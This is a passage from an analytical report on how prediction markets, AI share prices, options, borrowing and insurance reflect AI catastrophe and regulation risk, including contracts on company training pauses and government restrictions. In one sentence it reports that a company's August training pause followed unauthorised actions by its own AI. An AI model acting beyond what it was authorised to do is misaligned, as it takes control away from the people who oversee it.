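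| Event | Kalshi | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI halts some reinforcement learning, August | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Anthropic halts some reinforcement learning, August | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Anthropic delays its next model, November | Arguable | Probably no | Probably yes |

The two "unclear" entries come from the phrase "market capitalisation", which normally refers to companies with publicly traded shares. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had such shares in August, but Anthropic did by the end of November. The answer to a question about safety could therefore depend on the date of a share offering.

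The November delay is a hard case for a different reason. Anthropic hadn't begun the training run, and it is debatable whether a company can pause something it hasn't started. ABC News reported the delay on November 30 in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage, from November to January. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that it was moving more than 100 technical employees to work that included alignment.

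The announcement also came a month after the deadline of Polymarket's October contract. Unless Anthropic halted some other training in October, the contract should have settled as "no". Anyone who bought "yes" because they expected Anthropic to become more cautious would then have lost money despite being right about the company.

Kalshi's broad wording had puzzled at least one trader well before August. In a January 2026 comment recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*, the trader called the question weird because companies routinely pause development and delay models over safety concerns. Under a literal reading of Kalshi's terms, the contract would have paid out almost as soon as it opened in December 2024. It was still trading at a low price in June 2026, so most traders presumably expected Kalshi to count only a formal and widely reported pause.

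The low price therefore partly reflected how traders expected other people to describe events. Kalshi's full terms allow both the companies' own statements and *New York Times* reporting as evidence, but the summary on the contract's page mentions only the newspaper. Longterm Wiki describes the contract as effectively a bet on whether the *Times* will publish a particular kind of article.

### What experts expect governments to do

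In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the US, the UK or the EU would restrict a new AI system's first release to the public on safety grounds. The experts' median was 25% for 2028 and 75% for 2034.

If each date means the end of the year, the experts' answers imply a hazard rate of about 11% a year through 2028, 20% a year in 2029 and 2030, and 17% a year from 2031 to 2034. So the median expert expected governments to be slow at first and saw little chance of a restriction in 2026.

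Panelists who expected an early restriction noted that Anthropic had voluntarily held back its Mythos model, and took this as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They thought the earliest plausible trigger was the enforcement powers that regulators would gain under the EU's AI Act in August 2026. Those who expected a later date argued that companies' own restraint makes state action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how a product is used instead of whether it can be released.

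Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. The US government issued an export-control directive cutting off foreign nationals' access to both on June 12, two days after the survey closed, so the directive missed the institute's criterion by three days.

If officials had issued the same directive on June 8, it would have had much the same practical effect, and the panel's question would probably have been settled more than four years before the median date, although someone might have disputed whether export controls count as "safety grounds". The panelists who expected a late restriction can reasonably cite the episode as support, since the government restricted the use of a product after its release, as they had said governments do. But anyone who reads the panel's 50% as the chance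 that governments will intervene at all is underestimating that chance.

By early July Polymarket had a contract that did cover such cases. Orrery's *The market moved* gives a price of 31 cents for the US government removing public access to another Anthropic model before the end of 2026. That price implies a hazard rate of about 75% a year, nearly seven times the experts' rate for the period up to 2028. The gap doesn't show that traders and experts disagreed, because traders had seen the June directive and the experts had not, and because removing an available model is a different event from blocking a new one.

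### How accurate the prices have been

Few AI policy contracts have both a dated price and a clear outcome, so their record is short. The strict question about a pause on large training runs is the easiest to score, because none of the three companies it covers (OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic) is known to have announced one before 2026. The Metaculus forecast was 5% in October 2024, from 82 people. On Manifold, the same question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, stood at 4% in February 2025 and 12% in May. The Brier penalties for these three forecasts are excellent, at 0.003, 0.002 and 0.014 (0.05², 0.04² and 0.12²), though the question was easy to forecast.

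Traders did worse on a contract about the June directive. The Monexus' *When the model stops* (2026) reported on June 16 that Polymarket traders gave a 61% chance that American users would regain access to Fable 5 by June 22, so Americans had evidently lost access too. The model was still unavailable in late June, which makes the penalty 0.61², or 0.37. It came back later in the summer, so the traders were mainly wrong about the timing.

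Kalshi's pause contract, the third case, was priced at 10% on June 3, according to ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?*, and at 13% on June 8, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. On a plain reading of its terms, the August pauses make the answer yes.

| Question | Price | Answer | Brier penalty |
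|---|---|---|---|
| Pause of all large training runs before 2026 | 12%, May 2025 | No | 0.01 |
| Fable 5 back by June 22, 2026 | 61%, June 16 | No | 0.37 |
| Any safety pause before 2027 | 10%, June 3, 2026 | Yes, on a plain reading | 0.81 |

The average penalty is 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. But if Kalshi decides that partial pauses don't count, the last penalty becomes 0.10², or 0.01, and the average drops to 0.13. The traders would then score considerably better than the 50% baseline because of a ruling by the exchange's staff, even though neither the traders' beliefs nor the companies' actions had changed.

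Three questions are far too few to support a conclusion. The October contract adds little, because the penalty for a price of 40% is 0.16 if the contract settled as no. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about four in ten of the contracts they put at 40% should settle as yes, but checking this would take dozens of contracts.

### Thin trading

A contract can attract little trading even if it resolves soon and its winners will be alive to collect. ClearMarket's snapshot showed $4 of trading in Kalshi's pause contract over the previous 24 hours, and about $5,000 since it opened. In February, Kalshi's own page had shown a volume of $27,258. The two totals probably differ because Kalshi counts each contract at its $1 payout, while ClearMarket counts what traders paid. Kalshi's accountability rules apply only once a member's position reaches $25,000, about five times the total trading ClearMarket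 reported.

At that volume the price can be stale, and one person can set it. The difference between 10% on June 3 and 13% on June 8 might reflect news or a single twenty-dollar trade. Orrery's page can easily mislead a reader. According to its automatic commentary, the probability of another model's removal had risen slightly, possibly because traders were responding to new information, but the recorded change was 0.0 percentage points. The contract's total volume was $10,400.

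Other contracts on the same companies attract millions of dollars, so AI as a subject isn't the problem. CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* reports that traders had exchanged $6 million on the timing of Anthropic's share offering by October 28. Trading on Kalshi's contract on which company would have the best AI model at the end of 2026 had passed $8.7 million by mid-August.

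Bettors enjoy contracts on AI model rankings more than contracts on pauses, and they can profit from researching them. Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* describes a day trader who made $10,000 in a few hours in August 2025 after noticing that others had misread a public ranking of models. He sold long before the contract settled. Outsiders have no comparable information to study when betting on a pause, because the company decides in private and may tell nobody for weeks.

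### Traders who already know

The people who decide on a pause are best placed to forecast it. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November, so some of its employees must have known before the 30th that the run wasn't starting. Any of them with an exchange account could have bought "yes" on a suitable contract at little risk.

Kalshi's rules bar employees of the contract's source agencies from trading on it. These agencies are the four AI companies and the *New York Times*, whose reporters could affect the outcome by how they describe a delay. The rules also bar anyone with important non-public information. Polymarket rewrote its rules in March 2026 to exclude people who have confidential information or can influence the event, AP reported. These rules cover a cloud provider's engineer who notices that a customer's training run has stopped, but catching her would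 be difficult.

Officials have the same advantage with contracts on regulation. In July a White House teleprompter operator made more than $100,000 on Kalshi by betting on President Trump's speeches, according to CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order*. The CFTC later asked Kalshi to halt contracts on what Trump would say. It had argued in September that such contracts are easier to manipulate because they depend on one person's conduct, which outsiders may be unable to verify. An official who drafts a directive like the one of June 12 could likewise bet using advance knowledge. The CFTC's argument also applies fairly well to contracts on whether a chief executive will pause training.

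Insiders do make prices more accurate when they trade. They also drive other people away, and a standard model of dealing shows how. Suppose the true chance of a pause is 40% and one trader in ten already knows the answer. Those traders buy "yes" only if a pause is coming and sell it only if none is, while everyone else buys or sells at random. Among buyers, the chance of a pause is then

(0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.22/0.49 = 45%

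When a trader sells, the probability of "yes" is 0.18/0.51, or 35%. To break even, a dealer must charge at least 45 cents for "yes" and pay no more than 35 cents. If no traders had inside information, both prices could be 40 cents. The ten-cent gap makes trading expensive for uninformed traders, and as they leave, the share of insiders grows and the gap widens.

Prosecutors have begun to respond. The law firm K&L Gates' *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) covers coordinated enforcement by the Justice Department and the CFTC against insider dealing. New legislation has moved more slowly. In September, *Kalshi's Clout in Washington Grows as New Regulatory Efforts Languish* (Alfred, 2026) reported that even safeguards the exchanges supported had stalled.

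### Disputes over wording

Contracts on whether a named bill will be signed by a fixed date are among the easiest AI regulation contracts to resolve, because the outcome is hard to dispute. For example, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, on September 29, 2024.

A contract on "AI regulation" in general is much more ambiguous. In August 2025, Kalshi traders were betting on whether AI regulation would become federal law that year. Three months earlier, Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including ones made with AI. Many people would call that a federal law regulating AI, but it evidently hadn't settled the contract.

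Exchanges sometimes clarify the rules after the event has arguably happened. In March 2026, Polymarket opened a contract on when Anthropic would release Claude Mythos, or a model with all the features described in a leak. Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull'arrivo di Claude Mythos* reports that on June 9, shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5, the organisers added a sentence saying that any model Anthropic officially called "Mythos-class" would count. Nearly $3 million had changed hands, and traders who had bet on other dates were furious because they considered Fable much more limited than the leaked model.

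Large sums don't prevent such disputes. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a contract on whether Polymarket would launch its American exchange before the end of 2025. The company opened the exchange to a small group of testers in November. Traders disagreed over whether that made it "live", and the dispute went to a vote on a blockchain. Traders will find it harder to agree on whether a "meaningful limitation" on AI development has occurred than on whether an exchange has launched.

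Tighter wording reduces the disputes but can exclude important events. The criterion in the institute's question clearly excluded the June directive, the most important government restriction on an AI model so far. An exchange could instead list separate contracts for any restriction, a restriction on a new model and a restriction on a model already in use, but this would divide traders who are already scarce.

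### Whether a rule is adopted, and whether governance fails

Even a well-written contract on a rule measures only the chance that somebody adopts it. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American company. Astral Codex Ten reported in March that prediction markets gave a 28% chance that the designation would last.

That price didn't measure how much harm the designation would do if it stayed in force, because a trader could forecast the legal outcome correctly without knowing how broadly the designation would apply. The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had written that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, a ban that could have cut the company off from the data centres it depends on. Anthropic read the law as covering only work done under military contracts, a small part of its suppliers' business.

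Polymarket's price for Anthropic reaching a $500 billion valuation in 2026 fell from 90% to 76% after the announcement, then recovered to 83%. Traders seem to have thought that the designation would be overturned or do little damage. By October, Reuters was reporting that Anthropic's share offering could value it at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

No comparable pair of contracts exists for safety. A contract on a pause pays the same whether the pause reflects good governance or bad. Anthropic's August pause followed unauthorised actions by its own AI, whereas Amodei said that the November delay was not a response to any incident. A rise in the price of "yes" could therefore mean that traders expected more caution from companies or that they expected more accidents.

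Governance failure is much harder to write into a contract. One contract could pay if a company releases a model that failed the company's own safety tests. Another could pay if a regulator finds that a developer broke a safety law but imposes no penalty. In both cases the company holds most of the evidence, so the worst failures might never become public and the contract would settle as "no".

Exchanges could also list one contract that pays if governments restrict AI releases and a major AI harm event follows, and another that pays if the same harm occurs without restrictions. Dividing each contract's price by the probability of its condition (restrictions or no restrictions) would give the estimated probability of harm in each case. These estimates would be useful, but they wouldn't show whether restrictions reduce that probability.

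For example, suppose AI is equally likely to turn out dangerous or fairly safe. Governments restrict it in 80% of the dangerous cases and 20% of the safe ones. Without restrictions, the chance of a major harm event is 40% if AI is dangerous and 5% if it is safe, and restrictions halve both figures. The chance of harm is then

with restrictions: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2.5% = 16.5%

without restrictions: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%

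Restrictions halve the risk in this example, but contract prices would imply a higher risk where governments had imposed them, because governments mostly act when AI already looks dangerous. To correct for this, an analyst would need to estimate how dangerous AI looked to governments when they decided, which the contract prices alone don't reveal.

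## Hedging with AI shares, debt and short positions

Few event contracts cover large AI disasters, so investors who fear one have to protect themselves mainly with ordinary assets such as shares, bonds and options. If enough of them buy AI shares for protection, share prices rise, and an analyst could mistake their fear for optimism.

### Why fear can raise the price of AI shares

Chen's model contains a typical household, which trades listed shares, and a group of AI owners, who hold founders' stakes and other private claims on AI companies. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. If it happens, total consumption rises by 50%, but the household's share of it halves because AI displaces its labour. The household then consumes 75% of what it did before (1.5 × 0.5).

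The household can't buy the private stakes that would protect it against this loss, because some belong to founders and early investors and others are in companies that don't exist yet. It can buy shares in listed AI companies, which in the model pay 15% of all dividends before a singularity and 32% afterwards. Total dividends also rise by half, so AI dividends rise to 3.2 times their earlier level (1.5 × 32/15), while other companies' dividends rise to 1.2 times theirs. AI shares therefore pay the most when the household is poorer, which raises their price.

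The table shows share prices as multiples of yearly dividends. If there were no chance of a singularity, both kinds of share would sell for about 9.5 times dividends.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
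| 1% | 10% | 23.2 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

In the model, a greater risk of displacement raises the price of every share, but it raises the price of AI shares most. Extinction risk lowers prices, because a hedge is useless if nobody survives. With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, raising the chance that it causes extinction from zero to 20% cuts the price of AI shares by 23% and lowers the ratio from 2.0 to 1.7.

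Most of that fall comes from the lower chance of a survivable singularity. If a fifth of singularities kill everyone, that chance drops from 1% to 0.8% a year, and the table's row for a 0.8% chance with no extinction has nearly the same prices. Adding a 0.2% yearly risk of extinction to an unchanged risk of displacement lowers AI share prices by only about 3% and leaves the ratio at 1.7. The expert panel's forecast for rapid progress implies about the same 0.2% risk, which would be too small to detect in share valuations.

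It is also hard to tell whether AI share prices reflect fear of AI at all. The Nasdaq index, which is full of technology companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. Chen considers this consistent with the model, but acknowledges that growing profits explain part of the gap and that the S&P 500 also contains many AI companies.

Returns offer a possible test of whether investors hold AI shares as insurance, because people accept a poor average return on insurance. With a 1% chance of a singularity and no extinction, the model's AI shares return about 5.8% in a year when nothing happens, compared with 9.7% for other shares. A steady insurance premium would therefore make AI shares lag, but the Nasdaq has led. Growing fear could still explain its lead, since prices rise as people become more afraid, but so could growing profits or hopes.

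### What wider ownership would change

If households could buy enough of the private stakes to protect themselves fully, most of the premium would disappear. Chen's formula, again with a 1% yearly chance of a singularity and no extinction, then gives a price of about 9.1 times dividends for AI shares and 8.8 for other shares. The ratio between them falls from 2.0 to about 1.04.

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 was a small step in that direction. The company raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts its value at about $1.5 trillion, so the public could buy roughly 5% of it. Anthropic also planned to place $26 billion of shares privately with companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which would give their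 shareholders some indirect exposure.

Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). New shares often jump on their first day, and the simpler explanation is ordinary enthusiasm for a company whose revenue had grown 1,300% in a year. But demand from investors who had long wanted to buy the shares as a hedge and couldn't would also produce a rise like this.

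Ownership could affect regulation as well as prices. In one of the paper's examples, a singularity is more than twice as likely to help a household as to hurt it, yet a very cautious household would permanently give up 1% of its consumption to stop AI development. If it could buy the private stakes, it would let development continue. Chen warns that the general proposition behind this example is wrong as written and holds only without extinction risk. People with no stake in AI's profits plausibly still have more reason to support restrictions.

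Governments could provide similar protection by taxing the AI owners. In a more extreme version of the model, total consumption grows tenfold but the household's consumption halves. A 30% tax on the owners, even with a lot of waste, would leave the household with 3.5 times its original consumption. Investors who expected such a tax would need AI shares less as a hedge. A fall in AI share prices could therefore mean that investors had come to trust the government to share the gains.

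### When each trade pays

Buying AI shares protects against losing one's income to AI, but offers little protection against a disaster that also ruins AI companies. An investor who fears such a disaster might prefer to short shares, which means borrowing them, selling them and hoping to buy them back more cheaply. She could also buy put options, which give her the right to sell shares at a fixed strike price until a certain date. If the market price stays above the strike price, she loses only what she paid for the options.

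| Trade | When it pays | Can she use the money? | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy AI shares | AI profits grow, even if jobs disappear | Yes, if she sells before a catastrophe | Heavy losses if AI slows down or disappoints |
| Short AI shares or the whole market | Prices fall | Only if she and the markets survive | Fees, dividends, and more collateral when prices rise |
| Buy put options | Prices fall far enough before the options expire | Only if she and the markets survive | The full price of the options each time they expire |
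| Bet on higher real rates | Investors come to expect fast growth or extinction | Only if rates rise early enough | The bonds' yield, less interest on her cash |
| Borrow long | Humanity dies out before she has to repay | Yes, immediately | Interest, and repayment if the world survives |

Chow and colleagues recommended betting that real rates will rise to anyone who thinks transformative AI is close. They suggested shorting a fund that holds long-term inflation-linked US bonds. The fund had a duration of 20 years, so a one-point rise in rates would cut its price by about 20%. Larger rises have a less than proportional effect. A three-point rise would cut the price of a single bond that pays out in 20 years by about 45% (1 − e^(−0.6)), rather than 60%.

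The 30-year real rate has risen by about 1.6 percentage points since they gave this advice. On the same simplified calculation, anyone who followed it has gained about 27% before costs. AI is probably not the main reason rates rose, so a profit on this trade doesn't show that the investor was right about AI. An investor could also be right about a catastrophe and lose money, because fear of a catastrophe that some people would survive tends to lower real rates.

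Borrowing is the only trade in the table that provides money before anyone else changes their mind. Chow and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of human extinction within a year and can borrow $10 at no interest. She expects to repay only $5 on average, because she thinks there is a 50% chance that no one will be alive to collect. They suggest that worried philanthropists could borrow this way to pay for AI safety work.

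The advantage mostly disappears for people with less extreme beliefs. Someone who sees a 25% chance of extinction within ten years, or 2.9% a year, and otherwise expects a steady income should borrow only at a real rate below about 3.9% if her impatience is 1% a year. The US government can borrow for ten years at 2.91%, but few households can borrow so cheaply without offering a house as security. Some worried people accept far worse terms. Bet On It's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) describes a new prepaid bet in which Caplan paid $250 for a promise of $500, adjusted for inflation, in less than four years.

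### A correct forecast that loses money

Suppose an AI company's shares cost $100, and an investor correctly predicts that an accident will bring them down to $30 in three years' time. She shorts 1,000 shares, which brings in $100,000, and adds $100,000 of her own as collateral. Her broker requires that, after setting aside the cost of buying back the shares, the account still holds at least 30% of their current value. At a share price of P, the condition is

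200,000 − 1,000P ≥ 0.3 × 1,000P

and it fails once P passes $154. In the second year, an AI boom takes the price to that level. The broker asks for more collateral, she has none, and the broker buys back the shares. Ignoring fees, she loses $54,000. A year later the accident happens and the price falls to $30. She would have made $70,000 if she had been able to wait.

A three-year put option would have avoided the forced sale, because nobody can demand more money from its owner. But if the accident had been the start of human extinction, and the price had fallen only in the last few days, neither trade would have given her money she could use.

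Professional investors can also run out of collateral. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started the hedge fund Situational Awareness because he believed general AI could arrive within years. The Business Times' *Rise and fall of Situational Awareness* reports that he had no professional investing experience. He borrowed heavily to buy shares in companies such as the memory-chip maker SK Hynix. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness unwinds hedge fund with up to $24B* reports that he also shorted software companies such as Adobe, and that the fund had returned 439% by the end of June 2026.

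In July the AI shares fell while the software shares rose, and the fund lost 67% in a month. Financial Express' *‘Very expensive scars’* reports that Aschenbrenner compared the episode to a bank run, because shares associated with the fund came under extra selling pressure as it weakened. To survive, he sold much of the portfolio, closed every short position and repaid all the borrowing. The fund was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026).

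Aschenbrenner's fund shows that a view about the next several years is of little use to an investor who can't withstand a month of losses. He had mostly bet on AI's success, so his results don't show how a bet on disaster would fare. The fund's filing for the end of March listed put options covering $8.46 billion of technology and chip shares, but no strike prices or expiry dates, so outsiders can't tell whether the options were hedges or bets against the industry. If the fund still held them in July, they weren't enough to prevent the loss.

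### The challenge to people who expect doom

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, has argued for years that people who expect an AI disaster should bet on falling share prices. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), he accepts that nobody could collect on such a bet after the end of the world, but expects markets to decline beforehand. If prices won't fall in advance, he argues, people who fear disaster are predicting that no future evidence will persuade any more investors, which he takes as a sign that their argument is weak.

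By August 2026 he had made a more specific proposal in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), which was to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options with strike prices far below the current market and keep the rest of one's money in shares. He suspects that so few worried people do this because, deep down, they don't expect things to get that bad.

Cowen was responding to the writer Tom Chivers, who thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously but might kill everyone. Shorting the market would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Yglesias (2026) makes a similar point in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*. People worried about AI safety have mostly advised him to buy, including Nvidia shares and options that pay off if the whole market soars. He thinks the investors who really disagree with them are those who think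 AI is a bubble.

This is a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy, although Yglesias admits it is a little embarrassing that the worriers' portfolios look so much like the optimists'. Cowen replies that buying shares proves little, because someone who is completely wrong about AI can still earn a normal return on them. He is right that owning Nvidia shares is weak evidence of a belief in doom, but that doesn't mean someone with this belief should expect share prices to fall.

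Another common reply is that AI would take control before anyone noticed. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen finds it odd that people who say they can see the danger years ahead expect everyone else to miss it until the end. He adds that someone who buys options with savings and then dies suddenly has not had to cut her consumption. That is true if she would never have spent those savings, but otherwise she will have less to live on later if the world survives.

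COVID-19 is a useful test of whether markets react to a risk in time, and commenters on Chow and colleagues' post debated it. Some had worried about the virus since January 2020, but American shares began to crash only around February 20. Several people who bought put options before then reportedly made large profits, and they still had plenty of time to use the money.

A slower AI disaster could give investors the same chance. But another commenter imagined waiting a decade for the market to agree, then being rich with only three years of normal life left. Few investors would find that attractive, and most professionals can't wait that long. A commenter familiar with the trading firm Jane Street said nobody there makes multi-year interest-rate bets with the firm's money.

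### Extinction, survivable catastrophe and regulation

The worriers' replies mostly succeed when the risk is extinction. Cowen is right that their arguments should persuade more people as evidence builds up, but investors can become much more afraid of extinction without causing a crash. A share's price is roughly its yearly payout divided by the difference between the return investors require and the growth they expect. If that difference is 3%, an extra extinction risk of 0.2% a year raises it to 3.2%, which lowers the price by about 6%.

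A put option with a strike price 30% below the market would still expire worthless. Prices would fall that far only if the average investor came to accept an extinction risk of about 1.3% a year, or 12% a decade, without becoming more hopeful about AI profits. Someone who puts the risk at 10% this century can therefore expect other investors to adopt her view and still see no reason to buy Cowen's options.

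Cowen's case is much stronger for a catastrophe that most people survive. If a one-year put option on a broad share index, with a strike price 30% below the market, cost 1% of the index, the $10,000 he suggests would cover $1 million of shares. If a catastrophe halved the index, the options would pay the difference between 70% and 50% of that $1 million, or $200,000, provided the exchange still worked.

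The purchase breaks even on average if such a crash has a 5% chance each year. If the disaster left the investor as poor as the household in Chen's model, a dollar would be worth 3.2 times as much to her, and a 1.6% annual chance would be enough. Not knowing when the crash will come isn't a serious problem, because her payments, with 4% interest, would take about 15 years to add up to $200,000.

Few people surveyed see a risk that high. The expert panel's median for an AI catastrophe is about 0.09% a year, so someone who agrees with it would be buying the options mainly as protection against ordinary crashes. Someone who owns a lot of shares and expects a survivable AI catastrophe within a decade or two has a strong reason to buy them. Someone who mainly fears being displaced by AI needs AI shares instead, because share prices could keep rising while she loses her income.

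None of the arguments about extinction applies to regulation, because investors would be alive to collect their profits and prices can react within hours. Anyone already short chipmakers when Amodei called for a slowdown in September could have taken a profit on the next trading day. Options on the whole market would have been useless because the market barely fell, and even options on chip shares would have needed a strike price close to the current share price.

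Someone worried about AI catastrophe might still have a good reason not to short AI companies. Their shares fall when governments or rival laboratories agree to slow down, which is usually what she hopes for. If she thinks the companies will keep racing until something goes badly wrong, she should expect their shares to rise until then, and a short position would lose money during the years she considers most dangerous.

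## Insurance and catastrophe bonds for AI losses

A company that fears lawsuits after an AI accident would normally buy insurance. In principle, an analyst can read the premium much like the price of an event contract. If an insurer charges $20,000 a year for a policy that pays $1 million after a certain kind of accident, the premium is 2% of the payout, so the insurer presumably thinks the chance of such an accident that year is below 2%. In late 2026, few such premiums exist. Many insurers have prepared to exclude AI losses from their policies, and the few that cover them sell small amounts of coverage.

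### What insurers exclude

Most insurance against AI losses so far is unintended. It comes from ordinary business policies that neither promise to cover AI nor exclude it, which insurers call "silent" cover. The broker Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this category, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. For example, the law firm Fenwick says a cyber policy might pay for a data breach involving an AI system.

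American insurers can now use standard wording to remove much of their coverage for AI losses. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes policy forms for the industry, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Verisk defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

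| Form | Policy it changes | Losses it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

The exclusions are broad because of the words "arising out of". CG 35 08, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes coverage for any injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, and the office's CG 40 48 uses the same phrase. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* warns that such wording may exclude losses only incidentally linked to AI. For example, if a factory manager asked a chatbot to draft a maintenance schedule and a machine later injured someone, the insurer could argue that the exclusion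 applied.

By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law. State insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI losses by April, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), citing the news site The Information. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more and more insurers file to use Verisk's exclusion forms. Some insurers have written their own. WR Berkley reportedly proposed excluding any claim resulting from any use of AI, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

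These counts overstate how much cover has disappeared, because a filing only gives an insurer the option of using an exclusion. AIG and Chubb both have that option for Verisk's forms, but an AIG spokesman said in the Hindustan Times article that the company adopts the standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law says that insurers have made limited use of AI exclusions so far, and that policyholders should worry more about older exclusions for professional services or data losses, which an insurer might apply to an AI claim.

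Insurers have also been slow to exclude AI from cyber policies, the policies most relevant to an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July. In *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), the British law firm Stewarts expects brokers and customers to resist such exclusions fiercely, since a cyber policy that doesn't cover AI attacks might not be worth buying. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has already told insurers that it will recommend other providers to clients whose insurers exclude AI.

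CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that insurance has become the most important de facto regulator of American AI deployment, because many businesses can't carry out an activity without insurance. That may be true of a hospital or a small contractor whose customers demand proof of insurance, but it isn't true of the leading laboratories, which have grown enormously with far less cover than they want.

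### The policies on sale

A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, offers a policy that pays up to $50 million for errors by AI models. Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, two newer firms with links to the Lloyd's of London market, specialise in AI risks. A former Anthropic employee co-founded the second. Insurers often set the terms of these policies by running simulations to see how frequently a model makes mistakes.

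Some of these policies cover less than they appear to. According to Bloomberg Law, some insure only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, so a company that switches to a newer model could lose its protection. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. A strict insurer could use that exclusion against almost any large language model. Anthropic admits in its share-offering document that developers can't fully control what their models do.

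Premiums for these policies would be a poor guide to catastrophe risk even if every insurer published them. An insurer with a $50 million limit pays the same amount whether the customer's losses total $60 million or $60 billion. Its premium therefore depends on how often losses occur and how large they are up to the limit, not how far they exceed it. Testing a model for errors suits this kind of policy well because small errors are common enough to count.

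### How much the laboratories can cover

OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report retold by Insurance Journal (2025). Another person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only 0.3% of the $100 billion in damage that would count as a major AI harm event. Aon's head of cyber risk said at the time that insurers lacked enough capacity for companies that build models. (Capacity is the total loss that insurers are able and willing to take on.)

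A year later, large policies were still unavailable. The chief executive of Testudo said the biggest AI companies could afford billions of dollars of cover and were willing to buy it, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Insurers that specialise in AI estimate the companies' potential legal liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers hope to sell the missing cover, so they have an incentive to give high estimates.

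Anthropic warned investors in its October filing that no single insurer might have enough capacity or expertise after a catastrophic AI incident, and that potentially the insurance industry as a whole might not either, CBS News reported. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes a further warning that Anthropic may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

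*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already had to pay for losses its insurance didn't fully cover, in its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to reimburse other parties' losses without an upper limit. A customer whose own insurer excludes AI has more reason to claim under such a promise, so these exclusions could shift some losses back to the model's developer.

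Laboratories can also set aside their own money for future claims. EconoFact notes that some have considered using investors' funds for this, and OpenAI has discussed creating a captive, an insurance company that it would own. A captive makes sure that money is available when a claim arrives, but it doesn't share the loss with anyone outside the company.

According to thezvi, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand at the time of its filing. Together with the proceeds of its November share sale, that is about twice the damage threshold for a major harm event. But Anthropic also has computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, so victims of a disaster would be competing with its suppliers for the same money. An analyst can't infer from Anthropic's reserves how likely the company thinks a disaster is, because it would want the cash anyway.

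### Why insurers hold back

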